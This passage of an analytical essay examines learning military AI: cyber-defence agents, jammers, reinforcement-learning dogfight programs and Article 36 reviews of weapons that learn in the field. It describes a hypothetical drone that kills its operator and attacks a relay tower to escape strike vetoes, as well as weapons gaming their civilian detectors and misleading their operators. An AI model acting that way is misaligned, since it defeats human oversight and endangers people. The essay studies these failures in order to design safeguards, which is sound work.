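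The group first published its design in 2018 and revised it heavily in September 2019. The revision, Kott, Théron and colleagues' *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, gives an example of how the agent might choose its next action. A neural network takes in the agent's recent actions and observations and predicts a reward for each possible next action. If the predictions are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, the agent takes the third action. Learning changes the network's weights, which can change which action has the highest predicted reward next time.

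The design allows three settings for learning. To see how they differ, suppose the computer in an army truck picks up a kind of malicious program that no one has catalogued.

If learning is switched off for the mission, the agent relies on databases that people loaded beforehand, including details of the network it has to protect. It may still contain the new intruding program if that program behaves like an old one. If the agent fails, it will fail the same way against the same program tomorrow, and so will the agent in every other truck. The advantage for the army is that the agent in the truck is exactly the one engineers tested.

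When the agent is allowed to learn but not to act on what it learns, it keeps following its original instructions while it studies the intruder and reports its findings, either immediately or after the mission. Engineers can use the report to build and test a new version, which may help later trucks considerably but doesn't help the first one. This setting also uses some of the first truck's scarce computing power, and the findings are lost if the truck is destroyed before the agent reports them.

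With full learning, the agent's experience changes its behaviour during the mission. This is the only setting that might save the first truck from an attack its original instructions can't handle. But Kott and colleagues let the agent's databases, policies and goals all change in response to what it encounters. The databases correspond roughly to what the agent can recognise, and the policies to its method. Once the goals can change, engineers' pre-mission tests no longer show even what the agent is trying to do.

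There should be an option between recording and full learning. An agent could, for example, learn which of ten approved actions works best against a new intruder, while its goals and the list of actions stay fixed. The group's own text gives reasons for such an option. It says an agent that can learn its own reward function might be too flexible for some real uses, and it suggests doing that kind of learning in training, with a human or another agent as teacher. Its open research questions include the ethics of letting agents define their own goals on the battlefield and whether engineers can validate an agent's knowledge at all.

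Kott and colleagues offered the three settings because a computer on a vehicle may have too little capacity for constant learning; they did not present them as safety levels. As hardware improves, that reason for limiting learning weakens, so an army that wants the recording setting for the sake of control should make it a written requirement.

### AI models that find attacks people had missed

It is much harder now to doubt that software can discover new attacks, rather than just recombine known ones, than it was when the NATO group wrote. The group knew of no agent with the abilities it described, so doubt was reasonable then. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital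 signatures. Experts had examined HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

This matters for a limit on learning because reviewers might otherwise assume that a system will stay within the methods they know. But the conditions were very different from those in a truck. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computing, nobody had deployed HAWK, and people could check the result before anyone acted on it. An armed force could likewise use such a model before a mission to look for weaknesses, then test any countermeasure before releasing it. Better discovery therefore makes the two restrictive settings more useful too, since an agent can start its mission carrying information about attacks that no enemy has yet tried.

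### Do non-lethal effects justify more freedom?

Tilghman thinks electronic warfare is an excellent place to develop AI because "we're not asking AI to control a lethal system". He argues that a bad decision does little harm, since the system can correct it almost immediately, while being unable to counter an enemy radar is very risky. He concludes that a jammer can be fully autonomous "within the right constrained profile".

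A jammer that picks a useless signal can try another a moment later, whereas a munition that picks the wrong vehicle has no second attempt. Interference also stops when the transmitter is switched off. I expect few people would object to letting a jammer learn when it is used to protect an aircraft over open sea from a radar-guided missile.

The case is weaker for jammers that block communications, because soldiers and civilians use the same frequencies and often the same devices. A phone used to set off a bomb gives off much the same signal as any other phone, so a jammer that learns to block such phones may block every call in the village. The interference is temporary, but someone who cannot call an ambulance may die before it ends.

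Some jamming can also kill people indirectly. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that armies use jamming to divert satellite-guided munitions. If a jammer is rewarded only for making a munition miss its target, the reward is the same whether the munition lands in an empty field or on a street. The Growler jams radars so that strike aircraft can get through. If its software wrongly classifies a radar as jammed, a crew may fly towards a radar that still works.

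The law may do little to limit jamming that only interrupts a signal. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so such jamming may not count as an attack, and the rule of proportionality may not apply to it. Commanders would then have to limit the interference through their own orders and the design of the jammer.

A jammer is easier to limit than most weapons. Engineers can cap the transmitter's power, block protected frequencies and restrict the direction and duration of transmission. The stationary version of Pulsar can already switch individual sectors on and off. These limits are a better reason to give jammers freedom to learn than the label "non-lethal", because they hold even when the software devises a signal nobody foresaw. They can't protect a civilian who shares the enemy's frequency inside the permitted sector, so people still have to decide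 beforehand how much disruption to accept there.

The cyber agent has a similar limit. Kott and colleagues allow it to take destructive actions only on the computer where it resides, and only under rules of engagement. This keeps the damage away from civilian networks, although they accept that the agent may break the friendly computer it is defending. An agent sent into an enemy's network would not have this limit, and a method that worked on a military server could also disable a hospital that depended on the same equipment.

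### Judging success from inside the fight

All of these systems learn from their own estimates of whether an attack worked, and an opponent has good reason to make those estimates wrong. BLADE was meant to judge its effect from changes it could observe over the air. A radio going silent is weak evidence of success, because the operator may have moved to a frequency the jammer isn't monitoring. A radar going silent is equally weak evidence, because its crew may have switched it off for an hour.

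Suppose that, in the earlier example, response A works 50 per cent of the time and the software always judges its results correctly. Response B works only 20 per cent of the time, but half of its failures look like successes because the enemy quietly changes frequency. B would then appear to work 60 per cent of the time, and the software would rate it above A.

| Response | Really works | Fails but looks successful | Apparent success rate |
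|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 60% |

The software will come to favour B, which works less than half as often as A. More attempts won't correct this, because the estimate for B will settle around 0.6. An enemy who understood the system could produce the same result on purpose by going silent whenever the jammer used a harmless signal.

In JED's *How AI is Rewriting the Rules of EW*, Haigh says that military operations have historically lagged in checking whether they are having their intended effects. Her main remedy for manipulated data is diverse data, which developers can arrange before a mission but not during one.

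The estimate leaves out harm to civilians unless somebody adds it. A jammer's receiver can detect that an enemy radio has stopped, but not which phone calls have failed. If a wider or more powerful signal silences the enemy more reliably, the software will learn to use it and will record only the improvement.

Even the cyber agent's measurements are suspect, because it takes them on a computer that the enemy may already control. An intruder that stops setting off alarms may have left or may have learned to hide. An agent with full learning would treat the silence as a success and repeat whatever it had done just before. An agent limited to recording would send the same misleading report to engineers, who could compare it with reports from other machines before changing anything.

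## Air combat programs that found their own tactics before flight

American engineers taught software to fly fighter jets by letting it experiment in simulators, where it could lose millions of fights without destroying a real aircraft. The software developed tactics nobody had programmed. People could study these tactics before a real jet took off, whereas a jammer that learns during a mission tries its new signals on a real enemy.

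### The AlphaDogfight trials

In 2019 DARPA, which also funded the learning jammers, chose eight teams to test whether software could learn dogfighting, or close-range combat between fighter aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the contest and built the simulator, in which two F-16s fought each other with guns only. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory trained its strongest practice opponents through self-play, in which the newest version of a program fought frozen copies of earlier versions. Once it won often enough, a copy of it joined the opponents that the next version had to beat.

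At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' programs struggled just to fly. In the final, held on 18–20 August 2020, Falco, a program by the small company Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's entry by 16 kills to 4. It then fought an F-16 instructor pilot, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual-reality headset. Falco won all five fights, and according to the Center for Public Integrity, Banger never fired a shot.

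Heron told Aviation Week (*DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*) that Falco had trained for about five weeks against a league of 102 other programs, using at least 4 billion training examples. Falco also had advantages that no real fighter has. The simulator gave it the exact position and movement of both aircraft, without sensor errors. It didn't have to aim and fire a gun either, since an aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose. The result therefore showed that software could learn to outfly an expert in this simulator, but not how much of that skill would carry over to a real aircraft.

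### Why pilots avoid the attack that won

Falco usually turned straight towards the enemy, fired while the two aircraft closed head-on, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The US Air Force has training rules against this, so the Center for Public Integrity can't be quite right in calling it "unimaginable for human pilots". Pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at an angle of more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on.

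These rules exist partly to prevent accidents, a purpose that mostly disappears in a real war. But even in war, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and lose an engine. The simulator enforced neither rule. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the program, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely".

Banger thought that years of keeping to the rules had made him reluctant to take such shots, and that Falco exploited this. He said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take them in a real war. If he is right, Falco found a good tactic that people had trained themselves not to use. But the tactic depended on perfect information and a gun that never missed, so part of its success may be due to the simulator, and running more fights in the same simulator could not show how much.

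### How reinforcement learning reaches a tactic nobody asked for

Reinforcement learning favours whatever has raised the score, without checking the resulting tactic against what the designers intended. If they left something out of the score, nothing in the training teaches the program to avoid it.

The AlphaDogfight simulator scored damage with a simple formula, which applied between 500 and 3,000 feet:

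damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The formula gives 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet, so getting close is a large advantage. It does not include the direction of the attack or the danger of debris.

This score alone is hard to learn from, because an untrained program almost never points its aircraft's nose at the target and so earns nothing. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for steps that seem useful, a practice called reward shaping. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact rewards used to train Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second and also beat a human instructor pilot 5–0. The entry contained three separately trained policies, each able to fly a whole fight. One earned rewards for getting behind the opponent, as pilots learn to do. For the other two, the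 engineers replaced that reward with a penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent, regardless of which side of the opponent the aircraft was on. Those two learned to attack from all sides, including head-on.

The policies also trained from different starting positions, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But Pope and colleagues attribute the head-on attacks to the missing position term, and their explanation is convincing, because without a reward for position, flying round behind the enemy only delays the first shot. Lockheed's training method also rewarded the policies for keeping their actions varied, which pushed the search towards manoeuvres that a pilot might never try.

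A made-up example shows how much can depend on one number in the reward. Suppose a program gains 1 point for each win and loses 1 for each defeat. If it approaches from behind, it wins 55 per cent of fights and comes within 500 feet of the enemy in 5 per cent of them. If it attacks head-on, it wins 65 per cent of fights but comes that close in 80 per cent.

| Penalty for each pass within 500 feet | Average score from behind | Average score head-on |
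|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Training favours the head-on attack unless the penalty for a near-collision is above about 0.27. Whoever sets the penalty decides how many lost fights to accept to avoid a near-collision, and the penalty is zero if the designer never considers near-collisions.

Designers can close a loophole in the reward once they notice it. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) describes a dogfighting program that gets its final reward only when a missile hits the opponent, not for bringing the opponent down by ramming. But adding more rewards can create new loopholes. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards are prone to encouraging behaviour that designers did not intend, and limit the program's ability to find the best solution because the designer has already specified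 part of it.

Some researchers want self-play to produce unfamiliar tactics. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023), in *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, say they expect it to generate "new air combat tactics never seen before". The same search produces both useful tactics and tactics that exploit gaps in the simulation. Both score highly, so someone has to examine what the program is doing to tell them apart.

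### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known example of a badly chosen reward in a weapon never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the operator sometimes forbade a strike, which lost the drone points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

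Many news outlets reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, which the Air Force had never run. The story is therefore not evidence that any system has behaved this way, or of how likely one is to do so.

Hamilton's scenario does illustrate a real flaw in a reward. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 1 point, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone scores 7 if it obeys. If it may fire unless the operator objects, it can score 10 by killing the operator. But if it may fire only after the operator approves each strike, it scores nothing without an operator, so it has no incentive to kill. It might still gain by misleading the operator into approving more strikes. Hamilton's second step, in which the drone attacks the tower, shows why removing the incentive for a bad action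 is more effective than forbidding that action.

The reward alone isn't enough to produce this behaviour. A drone trained from scratch could discover the tactic only if its simulator contained an operator it could hit and it happened to attack the operator during training. A drone that kept learning in the field would not need such a simulator, because real operators and towers would already be there.

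### From the simulator to the X-62A

DARPA next put machine-learning pilots into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA (2023) reported that software from several teams first flew it in December 2022, against simulated opponents and with simulated weapons. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, but the Pentagon did not say who won. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

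*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights in this period and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The line count is a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because retraining can change a network's tactics without altering any code. The safety pilots could disengage the software at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights.

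The software learned on the ground, in a simulator, before it flew. Engineers then put the flight data back into the simulator for the next round of training (Los Angeles Times, *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader for a historic ride*, 2024). *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017) had proposed much the same cycle for uncrewed combat aircraft, but with a hard limit on the system's actions, because nobody could guarantee what a learning system might do.

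Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) gives the best public example of people examining a learned tactic in flight. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, had trained its program on millions of simulated dogfights a day. Test pilots noticed that the program closed in too aggressively for a gunshot and suggested a rule of thumb that tied its closing speed to distance. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. The engineers made such changes between flights, without waiting for a formal test event.

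The Washington Times (2024) points out that Falco, the 2020 program, had not yet trained on the rules that keep pilots safe. The X-62A teams did train their software on these rules, and DARPA says the software broke none of them during the dogfights, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. Shield AI's limits included a minimum separation of 1,000 feet, so the X-62A did not fly Falco's 100-foot passes.

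Shield AI tested its software in simulation and then on aircraft hardware before it flew. It expected each version to win more than 90 per cent of fights it started from an offensive position and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started from a defensive one. A long-established safety system on the aircraft monitored more than 200 limits and returned control to the safety pilot when the software came close to one, according to The Air Current. These arrangements explain how engineers could swap programs in minutes, as the Air Force Research Laboratory reports. But neither the Air Force nor the companies seem to have said who approved each new version, or whether that person looked at its tactics as well as its test scores.

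### Centaur and the flights since

In June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced that Helsing's program Centaur had flown a Gripen E fighter three times between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft for combat beyond visual range, where opponents use radar and long-range missiles, and told the pilot when to fire. A safety pilot was on board throughout. The third flight was against a real Gripen D. Learned tactics are therefore no longer confined to one American test aircraft or to gun fights. The companies described a program that had trained before flight, as the X-62A's had, and did not claim that it learned in the air.

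Later in 2025, the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin tested programs that had learned to evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, they began with dozens and put the best through increasingly realistic simulators, until students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would later fly. At least five programs reached the X-62A for about six flights. They mostly did what pilots expected, but in one case, to turn left, a program banked right and pushed instead of banking left and pulling, so the crew floated out of their seats. Although these programs were evading rather than attacking, the tests show that unfamiliar tactics can survive the move from simulation to a real aircraft, and that reviewers can miss some of them or decide to allow them.

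In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. This removed a major simplification of the 2020 simulations, which gave each program its opponent's exact position.

### Discover in simulation, examine, then freeze

These programs suggest a policy between banning new methods and letting weapons learn them in the field. A system may discover any method it can in simulation. People then examine what it found and reject or correct what they don't want, and the version that goes into combat is frozen. Its methods of attack can change only between missions, after a human decision.

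Examining the tactics before flight is the weak point, because reviewers can't read them off the network's parameters and have to watch samples of its behaviour. Pope and colleagues write that at Lockheed, a former pilot and an Air Force officer judged the AlphaDogfight policies by "watching a few playbacks". That was reasonable for a contest but would be weak evidence for approving a weapon. If a program does something unacceptable in 1 of every 100 fights, someone who watches 20 randomly chosen fights has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it. Software can search thousands of fights for a problem such as a pass within 500 feet, but only if someone has thought to look for it.

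Even when each part of a system has been approved separately, the system can learn risky ways to combine them. Lockheed's engineers froze their three policies and then trained a selector to switch between them up to ten times a second. Although each policy had learned to stay above the minimum altitude, the engineers gave the selector its own penalty for flying too low, to keep it from learning risky combinations. Similarly, a cyber agent limited to ten approved actions could learn what amounts to a new method by combining them in a new sequence.

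Freezing a model must also cover more than its parameters. Pope and colleagues ran the same networks with the same inputs on two types of processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The aircraft repeated its calculation 50 times a second, so the differences grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers reduced the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places. An army that moved an approved model onto a new chip would need to test it again.

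### What simulators leave out

Shield AI says that simulation does not match real flight exactly. For the missile-evasion tests, engineers compensated by randomly varying the simulated conditions, hoping that a program that coped with all of them would also cope with real flight. This helps with inaccuracies the engineers know about, such as errors in an aircraft's drag, but it can't help with anything the simulator leaves out.

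For ground attacks, the most important thing missing from a simulator may be civilians. The AlphaDogfight simulator contained two aircraft and a minimum altitude. A munition trained in a similarly empty world might learn to wait until a vehicle parks. In a real village, that could mean striking it beside houses, but people watching the simulation wouldn't see the problem because the simulation would contain no village. Test flights over a desert range wouldn't reveal it either. This policy therefore suits air combat much better than strikes on vehicles among houses, unless the simulator also models how people live around the target, which is much harder than modelling an F-16.

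### An enemy who learns while the weapon cannot

The contest rules barred the programs from learning during the final, but Banger could learn. In the fifth fight he took the combat down towards the minimum altitude, where earlier versions of Heron's program had often crashed. He survived the opening passes for the first time, though he still lost. If Heron hadn't fixed that weakness before the final, Banger might have found a way to win within five fights, and the same tactic would have worked against every copy of Falco.

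An enemy who captured a copy of the program could look for weaknesses in it at leisure. To help the competitors find weaknesses, the Johns Hopkins laboratory gave them its own practice opponents to train against.

Learning in the field wouldn't obviously solve this problem. Falco needed billions of training examples, while a real fight supplies only one and may destroy the aircraft that would learn from it. Reinforcement learning of this kind generally can't change tactics after four defeats, as a human can. An air force could instead approve several frozen programs with different tactics and choose one at random before each flight, so the enemy wouldn't know which it was facing. The crews in the missile-evasion tests already picked their program from a tablet. Reviewers would then have to examine several programs instead of one.

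Faster retraining would also help. The Aviationist (2026) reports Lockheed Martin's claim that its engineers developed, debugged and tested updates for the missile-evasion programs within hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field. Even so, a squadron that lost two aircraft to the same trick in the morning would have to stay grounded until the update was ready, or fly that afternoon with tactics the enemy already knew how to beat.

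## A weapon that learns to shoot better: a test from weapons law

An air force that can send a retrained program to its aircraft within hours has to decide whether a lawyer should review each new version first. Nobody can make that decision when a weapon learns in the field, so people have to settle beforehand which changes need a legal review. In *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, McFarland and Assaad (2023) propose allowing a weapon to get better at the same job without a new review, provided its learning doesn't raise the risk of unlawful behaviour.

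McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, doesn't oppose autonomous weapons as such. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes McFarland's view that no rule of international humanitarian law seems to preclude "a degree of reliance on machines". The 2023 paper is about the consequences of changes in the machine.

### What Article 36 requires

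Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the treaty to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty applies whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one.

The treaty prescribes no review procedure. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, Copeland (2024) describes the usual one. Reviewers first decide whether the item counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. They then check whether a specific rule bans or restricts it, as with blinding lasers, and whether it breaks a general rule, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a particular military target. Some states also add their own policy limits.

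A review can also end in approval with conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that accurately distinguishes combatants from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and tell commanders when they may use it. If the vehicle later learns to drive faster because it catches more targets that way, it no longer operates under the conditions that justified the approval.

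Reviewers have traditionally left distinction, proportionality and precautions to the commander, since these depend on the particular attack. Copeland, a colonel who directs operations and international law for the Australian Defence Force, argues that this no longer works when the weapon does part of the targeting. Reviewers then also have to examine each targeting function, set a standard for it and test it in realistic scenarios with different terrain, weather and tactics. The right standard is unclear. McFarland and Assaad report that an international tribunal required "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful and that at least two states require "reasonable certainty", but both phrases describe a human state of mind. Some commentators propose that a machine should do at least as well as a trained operator. Whatever the standard, a weapon that learns has to keep meeting it after each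 change.

All the stages named in Article 36 come before combat. The article's purpose is to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a review held after an unlawful attack is too late to do that. One review before adoption is usually enough for a rifle, because soldiers carry the same rifle that the lawyers examined.

In practice, the duty is weaker than the text suggests. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, according to Buchan, and they tend to keep the results secret. The United States hasn't joined but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. So even a perfect test for learning weapons would at first matter to only a few governments, though probably including several that are most likely to build them.

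### Aiming ahead of a moving target

McFarland and Assaad's main example is a weapon that locates targets and shoots them. It learns from experience that it has to aim slightly ahead of a target that is moving. How far ahead depends on the target's speed and on how long the shot takes to arrive:

lead distance = target speed × flight time

Suppose a vehicle crosses in front of the weapon at 15 metres per second and a shot takes 0.4 seconds to reach it. The weapon needs to aim 6 metres ahead of the vehicle. If it starts by aiming 4 metres ahead, its shots land 2 metres too far back, and it can use that error to correct its aim. Its job is still to locate and shoot the same targets.

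McFarland and Assaad call this optimisation, which they first define as pursuing a fixed goal more efficiently. A fixed goal is a poor test on its own, because people adopt new tactics to achieve goals they already have, so nearly any new tactic would pass. For example, the radar-hunting munition that learns to wait until vehicles park still has the same goal, but it may now strike them beside houses. McFarland and Assaad therefore add a legal constraint, and their test depends mainly on it.

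### Where they draw the line

In the full definition, optimisation means improving how a weapon pursues a fixed goal without increasing the risk of behaviour that the law prohibits. Such learning does not strictly require another review, though a state may think one prudent. A weapon does need another review if its learning goes further, for example by creating a new type of risk to civilians or increasing an existing one.

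McFarland and Assaad give the example of a weapon that would destroy more targets if it engaged them closer to civilians. If its original review was based on a certain distance from civilians, the weapon must not learn to attack any closer, even if doing so would greatly improve its hit rate. When the risk to civilians changes, someone has to reassess whether the state is still taking all feasible precautions in choosing its means and methods of attack, and they think that has to be a human.

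This is a much better test than asking whether the goal has changed. It would require legal review for the munition that waits for parked vehicles and would let a crosswind correction go ahead without one. But the test must specify whether risk is measured per shot or in total. If better aim halves the chance that any one shot harms a civilian, and the weapon now takes three times as many shots, the expected number of shots that harm civilians rises by half.

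| Version | Shots per mission | Chance that a shot harms a civilian | Expected harmful shots in 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| After learning | 30 | 1% | 30 |

Each shot is safer, but a hundred missions do more harm than before. Someone who counted risk per shot would call this optimisation, but someone who counted it per mission would want a legal review. A fixed limit of ten engagements per mission would remove the problem, which is one reason not to let the system learn to change mission parameters.

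The two halves of the line also don't always coincide. A weapon could learn something that raises the risk to civilians without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour, because proportionality forbids only excessive harm. McFarland and Assaad would send that change to a reviewer, who might approve it. This seems right, because the weapon should not judge for itself whether the extra harm is excessive.

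Even aiming ahead can cross the line. At long range, a shot might take 2 seconds to arrive, so the weapon would have to aim 30 metres ahead of the same vehicle. If the driver brakes or turns, the shot hits whatever is at the aim point instead. A weapon that has become good at leading its targets may start to take such shots because they now succeed often enough to be worthwhile. Its reviewers could let it refine its aim but keep its maximum range fixed.

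### Reviews that have to cover the future

Reviewing a learning weapon once, before fielding, would be simplest, but the reviewers would have to anticipate everything it might encounter, how each experience would change it, and whether the results would all be lawful. McFarland and Assaad doubt that anyone can do this for any but the most tightly constrained systems.

Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews after the weapon enters service. Vestner and Rossi, whom McFarland and Assaad quote at length, would certify a system for a limited set of scenarios, monitor it continuously and correct violations while it runs. But by the time someone examines a weapon, it may already have used a method of attack that nobody had reviewed.

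McFarland and Assaad accept repeated reviews if each one covers what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably come to do before the next review. The reviewers must also be sufficiently certain that the weapon won't go beyond that. A series of such reviews would satisfy Article 36, because each would still come before the behaviour it approves.

Suppose reviewers examine a gun on 1 March, when it fires only at vehicles within 800 metres, and plan to return on 1 April. If its learning could extend that range to 1,200 metres during March, they have to judge it at 1,200 metres in the first review. If it could reach that range in a single afternoon, weekly reviews would barely help, because each one would still have to cover the longer range. More frequent reviews make the task easier only if the weapon learns slowly compared with the interval between them. The condition therefore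 mainly concerns the scope of learning, and McFarland and Assaad say that meeting it will probably require constraints on how much a system can learn.

Reviews may also be delayed. McFarland and Assaad ask whether reviewers can count on timely access to weapons in combat, and whether armies can supply enough experts in the field. If fighting keeps the reviewers away on 1 April, their March approval no longer covers whatever the gun learns next. The sensible default is for the gun to stop learning on that date until someone renews the approval, and to keep working within the behaviour already approved. Otherwise it would learn without review during the heaviest fighting.

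The ICRC holds that the user must judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. If that is right, the condition is stricter for a weapon that learns on the way to its target. No periodic review can take place between activation and the strike, so an earlier review must have covered anything the weapon could learn in that time.

### Detecting civilians better, or loosening the limits

McFarland and Assaad draw on a distinction that William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, makes in *Dehumanization of Warfare* (eds. Heintschel von Heinegg, Frau and Singer, 2018). Boothby would accept a system that learns to detect civilians and other protected persons or objects more reliably, but would reject one that can "loosen pre-set constraints that reflect targeting law". For anything in between, he wants testers to establish how the learning is limited and whether every possible outcome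 would comply with the law.

The contrast is useful because it distinguishes changes by their direction. A weapon that is allowed to become more cautious, but not less, is easier to approve than one allowed to do both. The contrast also creates two practical difficulties for engineers.

An update can make a system detect people "more reliably" overall while making it worse at detecting some of them. Suppose a system watches 100 adults and 10 children, and detects 90 of the adults and 9 of the children. After an update it detects 97 adults and 6 children. The overall detection rate rises from 90 to about 94 per cent, but the system now misses four of the ten children instead of one. Testers who report only the overall rate would put this update on the acceptable side of Boothby's contrast. They need separate results for the kinds of people and places that the weapon is likely to encounter,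 including the rare ones.

A constraint can also become weaker without any change to its wording. Suppose a weapon must not fire if it detects a civilian within 50 metres of the target. If it is rewarded for hits, each civilian it detects there removes a chance of reward. If learning also changes its detector, the detector could become worse at finding civilians. The weapon could also learn to approach from an angle at which a wall hides them from the camera. In both cases, the 50-metre rule would still be in the software and the weapon would still follow it. To prevent this, designers should not use the reward for hits to train the civilian detector, and should check whether new flight paths reduce the camera's view.

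Boothby's demand that testers consider all possible outcomes is also very strict. A team can probably meet it for a single aiming correction with a fixed maximum. But a large network whose parameters can all change has far too many possible outcomes to test, so the weapon would fail to meet the demand even if most of them were harmless.

### When is a learned tactic a "method of warfare"?

Article 36 applies to new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, but Buchan reads "method of warfare" narrowly. On this reading, the phrase covers the structural use of a weapon, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks with swarms of drones, but not the particular tactics and procedures of forces on the battlefield. Waiting for a vehicle to park looks more like a tactic, so it is probably not a new method of warfare in Buchan's sense, even though it is a new method of attack in the everyday sense.

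A weapon that learns to shoot better may still need a review on other grounds, because a weapon that changes enough becomes a "new" weapon. Buchan holds that the change must be material. Software that defended a state's own networks needs another review if it now pursues intruders into theirs, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. People made the change in both examples, but McFarland and Assaad see no obstacle to treating changes that a system makes to itself the same way.

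The ICRC sets a lower threshold. It calls for a new review whenever machine learning changes a weapon's functioning in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. It doesn't make an exception for improvements. Applied to the same changes, the three tests would probably give these results:

| What the weapon learns | McFarland and Assaad: does the risk rise? | Buchan: is the change material? | ICRC: does it affect selection or engagement? |
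|---|---|---|---|
| To aim further ahead, within a fixed range | No new review | Probably no new review | New review |
| To detect civilians better, with no group worse off | No new review | Probably no new review | New review |
| To wait until vehicles park, in an area with villages | New review | Unclear | New review |

The ICRC test is the easiest to apply, since an engineer can usually tell whether a change affects target selection or engagement without estimating any harm. But nearly everything worth learning would trigger a review, so a weapon that adjusted its aim after every shot would need a review after every shot. Unless one review may approve a whole range of adjustments in advance, the test comes close to banning targeting systems that learn in the field. McFarland and Assaad's test allows much more learning, but applying it requires knowing the risk.

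Buchan's reading makes it easiest for a dangerous tactic to escape review, but the attacker still has other duties. The duty to take precautions also covers the choice of "methods of attack", as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) set out in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, and it applies to each attack whether or not Article 36 requires a review. A commander who doesn't know that the weapon has started waiting for vehicles to park can hardly take precautions about it, so someone has to tell the commander about the new tactic even if lawyers don't have to examine it.

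Buchan also concludes that states need not review AI weapons continuously throughout their lives, because only material changes count. Australia and some scholars suggest that they should. Copeland, for example, proposes a governance stage for monitoring a weapon's legality while it is in service. Wolf, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report on a meeting in Sydney that Copeland chaired, with experts from eight states, so governments are at least comparing their approaches. The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because Buchan's test requires a state to notice when a change has become material, and a state can't do that with a weapon that learns unless it monitors the weapon.

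### Who measures the risk?

A weapon can report that its parameters have changed, and McFarland and Assaad mention research on systems that would signal when they might need a new review. But a weapon estimates the danger to civilians using the sensors and software that may have gone wrong. If an update makes it overlook more civilians, its report will omit them too.

Counting incidents is also too slow. Suppose the original version harms a civilian unlawfully in 1 of every 1,000 attacks, and an update doubles that risk. The chance of no such incident in the next 500 attacks is 37 per cent with the update and 61 per cent with the original, so a clean record is weak evidence of which version is in use. It would take about 3,000 attacks without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, assuming that the weapon didn't change again in the meantime and that somebody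 recorded every incident.

The remaining option is to test the changed version on recorded or simulated scenes. This can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but Hughes's warning about software that only seems to work also applies here. Buchan similarly argues that when a weapon passes its tests for reasons nobody can explain, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* reports that many of the technical experts at a May 2025 symposium acknowledged that they don't yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons will reach lethal decisions.

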